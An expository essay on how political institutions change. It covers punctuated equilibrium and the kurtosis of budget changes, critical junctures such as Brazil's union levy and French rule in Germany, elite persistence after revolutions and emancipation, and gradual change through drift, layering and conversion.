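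The Three Mile Island reactor accident happened in 1979, after the policy monopoly had collapsed, so it cannot have caused the collapse. A few years later, Cohen and Lichter noted in *Nuclear Power* that utilities had ordered no new plants since the accident, although most scientific experts still supported nuclear energy.

Nuclear power's new image and venues may not fully explain its decline, since utilities could also have had economic reasons to stop ordering reactors. But in *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*, Delmas and Heiman (2001) found that the backlash against nuclear power affected the American and French programmes differently because the countries had different institutions, which fits Baumgartner and Jones's emphasis on venues.

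The newer policy has not proved permanent either. Illinois lifted its moratorium on large new reactors in January 2026 (Nuclear News, 2026), and *Just Nuclear* (Righetti, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes a federal policy that envisions rapid nuclear expansion.

Federal crime policy changed faster. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings about crime all increased together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues conceded in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006) that they could not say which of the three trends was the main cause. Positive feedback often makes this hard to determine, because each trend strengthens the others.

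Case studies like these can show how a sudden change happened, but not how common such changes are, because researchers tend to choose dramatic cases. To find out, Jones, Baumgartner and others studied budgets, which record small changes as well as large ones.

### Why neglect should produce a tall peak and heavy tails

Jones and Baumgartner argued in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* that if officials steadily adjust a programme's budget in response to many separate signals, the annual changes should follow a bell curve. These signals might include prices, the number of claimants and reports from local offices. Some support more spending and others less, so they partly cancel out. Very large changes are rare because nearly all the signals would have to support a change in the same direction. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent influences of similar size approximately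 follows a bell curve, even if the individual influences do not.

Now suppose officials ignore the signals until a problem becomes urgent. In most years the budget hardly changes, so the distribution of budget changes has a tall central peak. When officials finally act, they must make up for years of neglect, so the change is large. The distribution therefore has heavy tails, with more extreme changes than a bell curve, and relatively few moderate changes.

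Social Security followed this pattern in the 1940s. Congress had amended the programme substantially in 1939, but over the next decade it made only two very minor adjustments, despite repeated calls for reform and 54 bills in 1941 alone. Then in August 1950 President Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77% and greatly expanded coverage. Real spending on the programme had grown by 3% in the 1950 fiscal year, but it grew by 25% in 1951 and 37% in 1952.

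Kurtosis measures how far a distribution has this shape. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their average squared value:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / [average of (x − mean)²]²

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The table works through ten annual changes for each of two imaginary programmes, both growing by an average of 2% a year.

| | Steady adjustment | Neglect, then correction |
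|---|---|---|
| Annual changes (%) | −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 11 |
| Average squared deviation | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| Average fourth power | 19.8 | 658.4 |
| Kurtosis | 19.8 / 3.0² = 2.2 | 658.4 / 9.2² = 7.8 |

In the neglected programme, the 11% increase accounts for more than 99% of the sum of the fourth powers. Kurtosis therefore depends heavily on a few extreme cases. Ten changes are also far too few for a real test, because the kurtosis of ten numbers can never exceed 8.1, however large the jump. Researchers usually pool changes from many programmes and years to avoid this problem.

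### Decision costs and the size of the tails

If resistance to change causes the heavy tails, they should be heaviest where decisions are hardest to make. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) tested this in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, using 15 American data sets with more than 300,000 observations. They ranked the data by how much agreement a change requires. An investor can sell shares without anyone's permission, and a congressional committee can schedule a hearing fairly easily, but a new law usually needs both houses of Congress and the president. The table summarises the 12 series for which the paper reported kurtosis.

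| Type of series | What it includes | Range of kurtosis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to policy | Share prices, elections, newspaper coverage | 3.7 to 10.2 | 6.4 |
| Policymaking | Hearings, executive orders, laws, specialist coverage of Congress | 9.8 to 29.3 | about 23 |
| Budgets | Spending authority since 1947, total spending since 1800 | 59.6 and 85.3 | 72.4 |

The three groups were in the predicted order, but some of the series within them were not. Laws had a lower kurtosis than hearings, although laws are much harder to produce. Jones and colleagues expected House elections to have the heaviest tails of the three types of election and presidential elections the lightest, but the kurtosis figures were in the opposite order. A second method, which fitted curves to the tails, put both sets of results in roughly the expected order.

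The groups also measure different things. The budget figures are amounts of money, while the series on laws counts how many Congress passed on each topic, so a minor law counts as much as a major one. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from the measurements rather than from how hard it is to make decisions.

Large budget increases were more common than large cuts, partly because a budget can more than double but cannot fall by more than 100%. However, Jones and colleagues found that large cuts became scarce well before that limit, and suggested that people who benefit from a programme may be able to slow its decline. The budget evidence is therefore stronger for sudden expansion than for sudden collapse. It is also weak evidence of whether an institution survived, since Congress can double a programme's budget without changing any of its rules.

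### Other countries and authoritarian governments

Researchers have found similar distributions in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and the spending of Texas school districts. A 2009 comparison of European and North American democracies described the pattern as "a general empirical law of public budgets". Because nearly all these governments were democratic, the early studies could not show whether elections and legislatures caused the pattern.

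An autocrat has fewer people to persuade, so he might be able to adjust spending more smoothly. But he may learn about problems late if he censors the press and people are afraid to complain. *Budgetary change in authoritarian and democratic regimes* (Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues, 2017) compares these possibilities using budgets from freer and less free periods in the same countries. The researchers mainly used L-kurtosis, a version of kurtosis that extreme values affect less. A bell curve has an L-kurtosis of 0.123.

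| Country | L-kurtosis, less free period | L-kurtosis, freer period | Ordinary kurtosis, less free period | Ordinary kurtosis, freer period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0.515 | 0.446 | 98 | 74 |
| Turkey | 0.706 | 0.657 | 457 | 95 |
| Brazil | 0.354 | 0.321 | 87 | 231 |

L-kurtosis was lower in the freer period in all three countries. In Malta it fell from 0.652 under direct British rule to 0.569 under colonial self-government, and to 0.483 between 2001 and 2011. Baumgartner and colleagues concluded that the better information available to democracies outweighs the extra obstacles to making decisions. If so, the number of veto points alone cannot predict how sudden policy changes will be.

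The differences within countries are modest and smaller than those between countries. Turkey's budget was more punctuated in its freer period than Russia's was in its less free one. The result also depends on the measure. In Brazil, ordinary kurtosis more than doubled in the freer period while L-kurtosis fell slightly. L-kurtosis is probably the better guide, because a handful of extreme changes can dominate ordinary kurtosis. But the theory is meant to explain large, rare changes, so a measure that gives them less weight may miss something important.

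### Whether heavy tails reveal the cause

The political scientist Bruce Desmarais has questioned whether researchers can tell from heavy tails which process produced them. For example, pooling data from different programmes can create heavy tails even if officials never neglect any programme.

Suppose annual changes in every programme follow a bell curve. In nine programmes out of ten, such as pensions, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points. In the tenth, such as disaster relief, it is 30 points because needs vary so much from year to year. The kurtosis of each programme is 3, but the kurtosis of all the changes together is

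3 × (0.9 × 3⁴ + 0.1 × 30⁴) / (0.9 × 3² + 0.1 × 30²)² = 25

which is slightly above the average that Jones and colleagues found for policymaking. A bell curve for each programme therefore does not guarantee a bell curve for the government as a whole.

Jones and colleagues acknowledged that pooling might have mixed different processes. They found the same pattern in broader budget categories and in total federal spending since 1800, which doesn't pool separate programmes. These checks reduce the concern but don't remove it, because even a single series can combine quiet decades with major wars.

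Jones and colleagues also accepted that heavy tails can arise when decisions influence each other. If legislators copy one another, for example, a small shift in opinion can become a large one without any long period of neglect. The distribution of changes doesn't show how a problem developed or how much attention officials paid to it, so researchers would need to measure both and check whether the largest changes followed the longest neglect to distinguish the explanations.

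### Changes that continue for years

Pooling annual changes also discards their order. A budget that rises by 7% a year for ten years nearly doubles, although no single year's increase is large. But a large increase may have no lasting effect if the government reverses it the following year. A study of Texas school districts found that such reversals are common.

In *How budgets change*, Segal and Baumgartner (2024) examined 3,699 annual changes in US federal spending from 1947 to 2014 in chronological order and grouped them into runs in the same direction. A one-year reversal did not end a run if the next year's change more than offset it. Almost 65% of the changes fell in runs of four years or more. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, grew fairly steadily from $19 billion in 1967 to almost $500 billion in 2014, after adjusting for inflation.

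The 65% figure is less striking than it appears because budgets usually grow. About 64% of the annual changes belonged to runs of growth. If each year's change were independent, with a 64% chance of being an increase, about 40% of changes would still fall in runs of at least four years. Ignoring brief reversals would raise that share.

Segal and Baumgartner tested whether long runs could be evidence of steady adjustment, as some critics of punctuated equilibrium have argued. If they were, the changes within them should be closer to a bell curve, but the L-kurtosis was almost the same, at 0.584 for changes in runs of at least four years and 0.574 for the rest. A budget can therefore keep moving in one direction while its annual changes remain very uneven in size. They concluded that long runs are compatible with punctuated equilibrium, but their test still pools programmes, so it doesn't answer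 the objection that differences between programmes create the heavy tails.

They also found that six of the 202 long growing runs accounted for half of the total percentage growth, a measure that gives great weight to programmes that started small. Housing assistance grew about 450-fold between 1954 and 1975, from $326 million to $147 billion. Social Security grew only 60-fold between 1947 and 2008, but it added more than five times as many dollars.

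Slow change can also prepare the way for sudden change. The Food and Drug Administration gained major powers in 1938 and 1962, each time after a drug caused deaths or serious harm. Between those dates, according to the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, officials gradually built up the agency's expertise and the scientific case for stronger regulation. Their work is much of the reason the 1962 law took the form it did.

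### Predicting how often, but not when

Jones and colleagues compare large policy changes to earthquakes. Seismologists can estimate how often earthquakes of a given size occur, but they cannot predict when the next one will strike. Similarly, if 2% of programmes lost more than half their budget in a typical year, a government with 60 programmes could expect about one such cut a year, as long as conditions stayed much the same, but it could not tell from the distribution which programme would be cut or when. In 1955, someone using the theory could have predicted that some policy monopolies would eventually collapse, but not that nuclear power's would do so in the 1970s.

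It is also unclear whether a long quiet period makes a sudden change more likely. Scott Robinson and colleagues found in 2014 that a large budget change was more likely when another had happened recently. If pressure builds up during neglect, the risk should instead rise with time and fall after a large change has released the pressure. The finding could still fit this theory if a single reform causes large budget changes in more than one year, as the 1950 Social Security law did. Either way, a recent large change is a poor reason to expect stability.

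## What crises, wars and revolutions change and what survives them

Budget records can show how often large changes happen, but not whether a particular crisis changed an institution permanently. Political scientists study this by looking for critical junctures, short periods in which choices are unusually open and have lasting consequences. Wars, revolutions and depressions are the usual candidates. Most of these events leave most institutions in place, and even when a revolution strips a ruling class of its property, the grandchildren of its members may still have advantages.

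### A short opening with lasting results

In most years, the economy, the law and existing alliances leave a country's leaders few realistic options. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, argue that these constraints loosen briefly during a critical juncture. Leaders can then choose from more options, and their choices become hard to reverse. The juncture must be short compared with the period it affects, so a decade can qualify when the outcome being explained comes a century later, but not when it comes a year later.

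One example is Germany in January 1933. According to the historian Henry Turner, a return to full democracy was no longer possible that month, but a military government was. The army could keep public order, many officers were hostile to Hitler, and the Nazi party was losing votes. About a dozen people made the decisions that month that led to Hitler's appointment as chancellor on 30 January and to a regime that lasted 12 years. Turner concluded that they were free to decide otherwise.

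Capoccia and Kelemen also propose a score for how critical a juncture was. Let P₀ be the lowest probability of the eventual outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ its probability when the juncture ends. Let J be the length of the juncture and L the time from its end to the outcome. The score is

C = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(L / J)

If decisions made over one year raise the probability of an outcome 20 years later from 10% to 60%, the score is 0.5 / 1.51 × 3.0, or about 1. If decisions made over another year raise the probability from 90% to 95%, and the outcome follows two years later, the score is only about 0.03. Capoccia and Kelemen don't expect historians to calculate such scores, because nobody knows the probabilities. The formula shows what historians are comparing when they argue over which of two events mattered more.

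By this standard, a famous event can matter less than an obscure one. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that people could rely on European law in their national courts, and that it took precedence over national law. Capoccia and Kelemen doubt that these rulings were a critical juncture. The court had a lasting interest in strengthening European law and a steady supply of cases, so it might well have reached the same conclusions later. They give more weight to a clause in the Treaty of Rome, the European Economic Community's founding treaty, that lets national courts refer questions to the European court. The court built its authority through the cases this clause brought it. A low-level German customs official had suggested the clause, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects.

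### Near misses and missing reformers

Some critical junctures end with the old institution still in place. Capoccia and Kelemen call this a near miss when leaders seriously consider replacing the institution and narrowly decide not to. Suppose a democracy's chance of survival falls to 50% during a crisis and is back at 95% when the crisis ends. The crisis was a critical juncture, although a list of constitutions would show no change.

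Leaving out institutions that nearly collapsed biases research much as survivorship bias does. In several European democracies between the world wars, governing politicians made decisions that helped prevent a collapse. A researcher who studied only the democracies that collapsed could not tell which decisions caused the collapses, because politicians in the surviving democracies might have made many of the same ones.

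Soifer (2010), in *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures*, distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints on change, from productive conditions, which produce the change while the constraints are loose. Defeat in war might create a permissive condition by discrediting a military government. Whether civilians then take over may depend on a productive condition, such as a party able to govern. Without such a party, the generals may recover their position. Even a capable party has no opening while the military government is secure.

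Britain's Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote and redistributed seats in Parliament, decades after the public and part of the elite began to want reform in the mid-18th century. Demand rose in periods of economic distress and fell during national emergencies, but for decades it produced no reform. The political scientist Thomas Ertman, cited in Capoccia's *Critical Junctures*, attributes the breakthrough to political decisions made between 1827 and 1835, especially by the Duke of Wellington and Robert Peel. Other scholars think pressure for reform had been building continuously. If Ertman is right, earlier periods of distress failed to produce reform because no politician assembled a coalition for it, even though enough people wanted it.

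### How Brazil brought unions under state control

The best-known study of critical junctures is *Shaping the Political Arena* (1991), by Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier. It compares how eight Latin American countries brought organised labour into politics in the first half of the 20th century. As Capoccia summarises it, the state led this process in some countries and a political party led it in others. The process lasted between nine and 23 years, depending on the country.

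In Brazil the state brought unions under its control. Getúlio Vargas seized power in 1930, after the Depression had weakened the coffee-growing elite that dominated the old republic. His government legalised unions but recognised only those that accepted its supervision. It restricted strikes, funded the unions through a compulsory levy on workers, and in 1943 gathered the rules into a single labour code. In Mexico the governing party instead recruited unions as supporters and gave them a formal place inside the party.

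Collier and Collier traced much of each country's later politics to this difference. Mexico's governing party kept the support of the unions and held the presidency until 2000. In Brazil, no strong centre party had the workers' loyalty when Vargas fell in 1945. Politics became polarised, and the army seized power in 1964. This account is plausible, but eight countries are too few to rule out other explanations, and Brazil's coup also had more immediate causes, such as high inflation and fear of communism.

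It is easier to show that the union rules persisted. Brazil's union levy survived the fall of Vargas, the coup of 1964 and the return to civilian rule in 1985. The 1988 constitution ended the government's power to intervene in unions but kept the levy, which by then paid for thousands of union offices. Congress made the levy voluntary only in 2017. Brazil's changes of regime were therefore not critical junctures for the way it funded unions. Capoccia and Kelemen warn that an upheaval that transforms one institution may leave the institutions around it unchanged.

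### Whether "critical juncture" is only a label

Scholars disagree about whether a critical juncture must be a large change, whether leaders must have had a free choice, whether institutions must change, and whether countries must end up on different paths (Collier and Munck 2022, *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*). Because these criteria are disputed, researchers can easily apply the label after the fact. A researcher who starts with a long-lasting institution and looks back for its origin will usually find some upheaval around that time.

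Capoccia and Kelemen recommend using documents from the time to establish which options leaders considered, how close they came to choosing a different one, and what would probably have followed. This method can show that leaders could have chosen differently, as Turner tried to do for Germany. It provides much weaker evidence that their choice caused something decades later, because the historian also has to guess how people would have responded to a different choice in the meantime.

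Collier and Munck also report the criticism that this research concentrates on outside shocks and neglects gradual change. People can credit a dramatic event with a change that was already under way. The Three Mile Island accident, for example, could easily get the credit for a change in American nuclear policy that had begun before it. Capoccia and Kelemen accept that slow change can also transform an institution, and they regard critical junctures as rare.

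An opening can also lead to chronic instability, as the political scientist Michael Bernhard argued in 2015. Many of the Dominican Republic's 29 constitutions must have followed some kind of opening, but few settled how to govern the country. If researchers define a critical juncture as having a lasting result, they will leave such cases out and then find that critical junctures always have lasting results. To learn how often openings lead to stable institutions, they would have to list the openings first and then see what followed, as Lewis did with agencies.

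### When a crisis leaves less choice

Researchers usually expect critical junctures to send countries in different directions, because leaders are less constrained. *Power and Convergent Institutional Change* (Traversa, 2026) argues that a crisis can also tighten constraints. If it gives a few powerful actors more leverage, or changes many governments' incentives in the same way, governments may quickly adopt similar institutions. Traversa calls this a focal juncture.

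His main example is the Latin American debt crisis. Governments there had borrowed heavily at floating interest rates in the 1970s. Rates rose sharply after the United States began to fight inflation in 1979, and in 1982 Mexico suspended payments on its debt. Private lending to the region collapsed. To get new loans or easier terms, governments had to satisfy foreign banks, international financial institutions and the governments of rich countries, which set deadlines for particular reforms.

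Traversa tracks 17 countries on an index of trade, finance, taxation, privatisation and labour rules, where 0 means extensive state intervention and 1 means full liberalisation. The average rose from about 0.55 in 1982 to above 0.80 in 1994. Differences between countries narrowed markedly, even though they had entered the crisis with different debts, inflation rates and political regimes.

Part of this narrowing may come from the scale, since countries near its upper limit have less room to differ. The narrowing was also greatest after 1989, seven years into the crisis, when state planning was losing support around the world. Traversa attributes the convergence to the penalties for refusing reform, not to imitation, but the index alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. Comparing governments that badly needed foreign loans with similar ones that did not would help test Traversa's explanation.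 If both groups reformed equally, pressure from creditors was probably not the main cause.

He also describes governments converging without coordination. As capital became more mobile from the 1970s onwards, many governments moved towards taxes that investors could not easily escape, such as value added tax. In both of his examples, knowing what constrained governments would have helped a forecaster more than knowing who was in office.

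### German territories under French rule

Between 1792 and 1815, French armies imposed similar reforms on some German territories but not others. They abolished the remains of serfdom and the guilds, which had restricted who could practise a trade. They also introduced a civil code under which everyone was equal before the law. Some economists, including Friedrich Hayek, have doubted that institutions designed in this way can work well. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson, 2011) tested whether the reforms helped or harmed the economy.

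France occupied territories mainly to defend itself and spread its revolution, not because it expected them to industrialise. The study compares eight territories that France ruled for three to 19 years with 11 that it never ruled. It measures prosperity by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. The main comparison leaves out six unoccupied territories that lay east of the river Elbe and had stronger feudal traditions.

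Whether the reforms survived Napoleon's defeat depended on who took over. Most of the Rhineland went to Prussia, which was carrying out reforms of its own, and a new local elite fought successfully to keep the French codes. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old dynasties returned and reversed most of the changes. Hanover brought back its guilds and kept them until 1869.

Acemoglu and Cantoni calculated how many years, on average, four reforms had been in force in each territory. By 1850 the average was 50 years in the Rhineland but only 14 in Hanover, less than the 16-year average for territories west of the Elbe that the French never occupied. Baden, also unoccupied, had 34 years, partly because it adopted a version of the French code in 1810.

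The table shows the share of people living in towns.

| Year | Occupied territories | Unoccupied territories west of the Elbe | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 1800 | 11.8% | 8.5% | 3.3 |
| 1850 | 15.0% | 12.4% | 2.6 |
| 1875 | 28.7% | 22.2% | 6.5 |
| 1900 | 43.6% | 35.6% | 8.0 |

The gap widened most after 1850, when industry was spreading across Germany. Acemoglu and Cantoni suggest that the reforms mattered most once there were new technologies to adopt. Banerjee and Iyer give a similar explanation for why the effects of landlord rule in India appeared only with the Green Revolution. But the reforms can hardly explain the roughly two-fifths of the 1900 gap that already existed in 1800, when French rule had reached only the Rhineland and the neighbouring Palatinate and had lasted about five years there.

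Acemoglu and Cantoni estimated that each year of French rule raised the urban share of the population in 1900 by 0.63 percentage points, or about 12 points for the Rhineland's 19 years. That estimate is not statistically significant on its own. When they tested the effects in 1850, 1875 and 1900 together, the p-value was 0.05 if they gave larger territories more weight, but 0.46 if they weighted all territories equally. The p-value was 0.13 when they excluded part of the coal-rich Ruhr. The occupied territories also mostly lie next to each other, which weakens the evidence further.

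A further estimate attributes the effect of French rule to the reforms. It assumes that occupation affected urban growth only through them, but occupation also led to the transfer of the Rhineland and Westphalia to Prussia, whose later policies could have helped towns there. The economic historians Michael Kopsidis and Daniel Bromley called the causal claim doubtful in a 2016 critique. Acemoglu and Cantoni are more confident that the reforms did no lasting harm than that they did good, since the positive effects are significant only in some versions of the analysis. The study is better evidence about what happens to imposed rules. They lasted where the new ruler and a local elite wanted to keep them, and mostly disappeared where the old rulers came back.

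### The grandchildren of China's old elite

China's Communist government went much further than the French by trying to abolish the elite itself. In the land reform of the early 1950s, officials classified rural families as landlords, rich peasants, middle peasants or poor peasants, and took land from those at the top. During the Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976, the authorities suspended university entrance examinations and persecuted many people from formerly wealthy families.

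In *Persistence through Revolutions*, Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020) used newly digitised archives, modern surveys and census data to compare descendants of the old elite with descendants of other families. The revolutions made the population more equal in the short run, but the old pattern has since re-emerged. The grandchildren of the pre-revolutionary elite earn 17% more than people from other families. A later version of the study puts the difference at 16% and finds that the grandchildren also have more schooling.

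These grandchildren could not have inherited their families' estates. Alesina and colleagues argue that parents passed on skills and values, and that ties between relatives survived. For example, the grandchildren were more likely than others to believe that hard work leads to success. These skills, values and ties may have been worth little while the state assigned jobs and set wages, and more once market reforms began in the late 1970s.

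The main difficulty is that the survey could include only families still in China. Many landlords had died in the violence of the land reform, and others had fled to Taiwan or Hong Kong. The study overstates how well an elite recovers from a revolution if the families who stayed and survived were unusually adaptable, but understates that recovery if the richest and best-educated left. The families' values are also hard to separate from other things that relatives share, such as where they live.

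The 17% figure is also consistent with the revolutions having had a lasting effect. Landlords had typically owned many times as much land as poor peasants, so the gap between the two groups of families is probably much smaller than it once was. The ranking partly returned, but without the system of land ownership that had supported it.

### Slaveholding families after emancipation

Emancipation in the United States left Southern slaveholders most of their land but wiped out their wealth in enslaved people, which had made up close to half the wealth of the South in 1860. They received almost no compensation. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) uses census records to follow white Southern families after this loss.

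They compared households that had been equally wealthy in 1860 but had held different amounts of their wealth in enslaved people. Suppose two families each had $20,000. One had $15,000 in land and $5,000 in enslaved people, and the other had the reverse. Emancipation cost the first family a quarter of its wealth and the second three-quarters. Comparing equally wealthy families separates the effect of the loss from the advantages of coming from a wealthy home.

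Households that had owned more enslaved people were substantially poorer by 1870 than households that had once been equally wealthy. But their sons had almost entirely caught up by 1900, and their grandsons fully by 1940. Ager, Boustan and Eriksson think marriage into other elite families, and connections with them, may have helped. They found less evidence that skills or a talent for business explained the recovery, which differs from Alesina and colleagues' account of China.

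The evidence on later generations is less direct than the evidence on the original loss. The census stopped asking about wealth after 1870, so the researchers had to infer the sons' position from information such as their occupations. They also had to match families across censuses by details such as names, ages and birthplaces. False matches would mix unrelated people into both groups and make the groups look more alike, which could be mistaken for recovery. If 10% of matches were wrong at each of three steps, 27% of the chains from grandfather to grandson would contain at least one error.

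The study compares white families with each other, so it measures how well former slaveholders recovered, not how much emancipation changed the lives of the people they had enslaved. Emancipation greatly changed the legal status of nearly four million people. But most received no land, and by the early 20th century Southern states had taken the vote from most Black men. The families that had profited from slavery kept their standing among white Southerners after it ended.

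### Why most crises overturn so little

A new government can abolish a law or cancel a property title in a day, because both depend on officials to enforce them. New rules can disappear as quickly as old ones, as they did in Hanover. Education and business ties can survive because people keep them wherever they go and pass them on at home. A government could remove these advantages only by breaking up families or driving them out. Attitudes can last in the same way, although the evidence from China is not enough to establish how much they contribute to later success.

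Most crises don't change the rules at all. For a crisis to change an institution lastingly, it has to weaken whatever protects that institution, someone has to have both an alternative and the power to impose it, and the alternative has to survive until enough people depend on it. Suppose the chances of these three things are 50%, 40% and 50%. If they are independent, only one crisis in ten will produce a lasting change in that institution. A country can therefore go through several crises in a century and still keep most of its institutions.

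A crisis can also make people more reluctant to experiment. During a war or a financial panic, a government needs tax offices, courts and ministries that already work, and reformers may postpone their demands, as they did in Britain before 1832. A new government has the same need, and may keep its predecessor's offices, and even its constitution, until it has the time and support to replace them.

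## How institutions change without being abolished

An institution can survive and still become very different. Britain's Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish the House of Lords, an unelected chamber made up mostly of hereditary aristocrats. It had several chances but never did. In 1911 a Liberal government took away the chamber's power to veto most laws, in 1958 a Conservative government began appointing members for life, and in 1999 a Labour government removed most of the hereditary members. Mahoney and Thelen note in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* that by the 2000s the Lords had become a significant defender of civil liberties.

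### Drift, layering, conversion and displacement

Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four forms of change. In drift, a rule stays the same but its effects change, because conditions shift and nobody updates it. In layering, people add new rules beside or on top of the old ones. In conversion, they use an existing rule for a new purpose. In displacement, new rules replace the old ones, either suddenly or over many years.

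In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), Hacker used drift to question the view that American social policy had been stable since the 1970s. He agreed with Pierson that most programmes had survived attempts to cut them. But work had become less secure for many men, divorce had become more common, and fewer low-paid workers had health insurance from their employers. Programmes designed for families with one steadily employed breadwinner therefore covered less of the risk that families faced, even though the programmes' rules had hardly changed.

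Drift can be accidental, or it can happen because someone blocks an update. In 1974 Congress passed a law on workplace pensions and other benefits. A clause that almost nobody noticed at the time exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Many companies then switched to such plans. When states later tried to help the growing number of uninsured people, the clause hindered them. To keep the exemption, employers only had to stop Congress from amending it. Drift is not always permanent, since Congress greatly expanded health coverage in 2010.

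Social Security is an example of layering. In 1981 Congress made tax-favoured individual retirement accounts available to all workers, and Republicans expanded such tax breaks in the late 1990s and early 2000s. None of this changed Social Security's own rules, but people with private savings might eventually care less about defending the public scheme. If the aim was to weaken support in this way, it had not succeeded by 2005, when President Bush's plan for private accounts failed.

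Thelen's main case of conversion is vocational training in Germany. Her account, as described in *Shift Happens* (Mahoney 2017), begins with an 1897 law that the government introduced to shore up its support among conservative craftsmen. Trade unions opposed this system of training inside firms, but as more of their members gained qualifications through it, they came to want control of it, and today they help run it. The idea that firms should train workers under collective supervision survived even the Nazi period. The case is not pure conversion, because the groups involved also renegotiated the rules from time to time, and a 1969 law gave unions a formal role.

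China's move away from central planning shows that displacement can be gradual. From the late 1970s, the government increasingly let farms and factories sell at market prices whatever they produced beyond their state quotas. The market grew much faster than the plan, and by the mid-1990s most goods were sold at market prices.

### Predicting which form will occur

Mahoney and Thelen argue that the form of change depends on how easily an institution's defenders can veto changes and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing its rules. If vetoes are strong and a rule is precise, for example, reformers cannot repeal or bend it, so they add new rules alongside it. If vetoes are weak and the rule is vague, reformers may find it easier to redirect the rule to a new purpose than to replace it.

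Hacker had earlier proposed a similar scheme, which Mahoney and Thelen adapted. The two versions make different predictions in every case.

| Barriers to formal change | Discretion in applying the rule | Hacker | Mahoney and Thelen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Little | Drift | Layering |
| Strong | Much | Conversion | Drift |
| Weak | Little | Layering | Displacement |
| Weak | Much | Formal revision or replacement | Conversion |

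Part of the difference comes from how they measure the conditions, since Hacker also counts a policy as hard to convert if it has strong supporters. But they also seem to mean different processes by drift. Hacker is mainly interested in rules that go out of date, such as a benefit fixed in dollars, which loses value through inflation even if officials have no discretion. Mahoney and Thelen include lax enforcement, which does require discretion. In Kenya, for instance, fraudsters sold fake land documents. Politicians neglected to stop them and later traded protection of property for political support. The land law stayed in place while the documents became less trustworthy.

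Strong vetoes also don't protect every institution equally. In 1996 Congress replaced the main cash benefit for poor families, despite the many veto points in the American system. Hacker points out that the people who received this benefit were poorly organised, unlike pensioners. A veto point helps an institution only if someone with enough power wants to use it. The two schemes are therefore more useful for listing reformers' options than for predicting which one they will choose.

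### How a stable institution can undermine itself

Game theorists call an institution self-enforcing if following it is each person's best choice, given what everyone else is expected to do. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, argue that such an institution can be ended by its own effects as well as by outside events. Over decades, it may change people's wealth, loyalties or military strength, which are among the conditions that make it worth following.

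Greif and Laitin call such conditions quasi-parameters. Someone deciding what to do this year can treat them as fixed, but they change in the long run. Small changes rarely affect behaviour, because people may miss them and expect everyone else to carry on as before. An institution is self-reinforcing if these changes let it survive in a wider range of circumstances, and self-undermining if they narrow that range.

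Suppose an institution needs the support of 40% of the population to survive. It starts with 70% but loses one point a year because of its own side effects. After t years its margin of safety, in percentage points, is

M(t) = 30 − t

A scandal in year 10 that temporarily lowers an institution's support from 60% to 55% doesn't end it. The same scandal in year 26 lowers support from 44% to 39%, and the institution ends. It would have lasted only four more years without the scandal, though people might blame the scandal for its end.

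Now suppose that every year brings a temporary shock of between zero and ten points, all sizes equally likely. The institution can't end in its first 20 years, because its margin is at least ten points. Its hazard rate is then 10% in year 21, 20% in year 22 and 30% in year 23. By the end of year 23, about half of all such institutions would have ended. After its first 20 years, the institution would have almost no chance of lasting another 20, although an observer who had seen it survive every shock might reasonably expect it to.

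Medieval Genoa is one of Greif and Laitin's historical cases. The city's leading families formed a self-governing commune around 1096. Its two strongest clans cooperated because each could deter the other from seizing power. Their cooperation made the city richer, which made it more tempting to seize. The clans therefore fortified parts of the city, recruited followers and taught their members to avenge insults to the clan.

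From 1154 Emperor Frederick Barbarossa tried to regain control of northern Italy, and the threat kept Genoa's clans at peace while the city's trade expanded. In 1164 civil wars in Germany distracted him. Genoa was then about as free from outside danger as it had been before 1154, but this time it fell into a long civil war. Greif and Laitin conclude that the city's new wealth and the clans' preparations for war had made the old balance unstable.

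In 1194 a later emperor, who needed Genoa's navy, pressed the clans to accept a podestà, an outsider hired for a year to govern with his own soldiers and judges. The city paid him at the end of his term. A clan that seized power would have had no reason to pay him, so he had reason to help the other clans stop it. The arrangement restored peace for a while, but the clans kept arming themselves and the new system eventually collapsed too.

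Venice had similar clans and a similar trading economy, but it shared offices and profits among all the important clans and chose its leader partly by lot. A clan had little to gain from building up its forces, so the clans weakened and the system became more secure. In *A theory of political divergence and gradual institutional change*, Yang models a related process, in which coalitions between rulers, elites and commoners determine policies that slowly change who holds wealth and power.

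Genoa is a useful case because it faced similarly little outside danger before 1154 and after 1164, but with very different results. However, the decade of imperial threat in between could have changed the city in ways the chronicles do not record. The comparison with Venice is weaker, since Venice's clans may have been more equal from the start. Mahoney and Thelen also object that researchers can't use the theory to predict which conditions an institution will change, which makes it hard to test except in hindsight.

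### Capoccia's objection

In *When do institutions “bite”?*, Capoccia accepts that gradual change is common but argues that theories like Mahoney and Thelen's make institutions look too easy to reshape. These theories explain how people reinterpret rules or build coalitions against them, but explain less about how the institutions themselves determine who can do this successfully. Thelen points out that the losers of a political fight do not disappear. Capoccia replies that this is nearly always true, so it can't explain why some institutions change and others don't.

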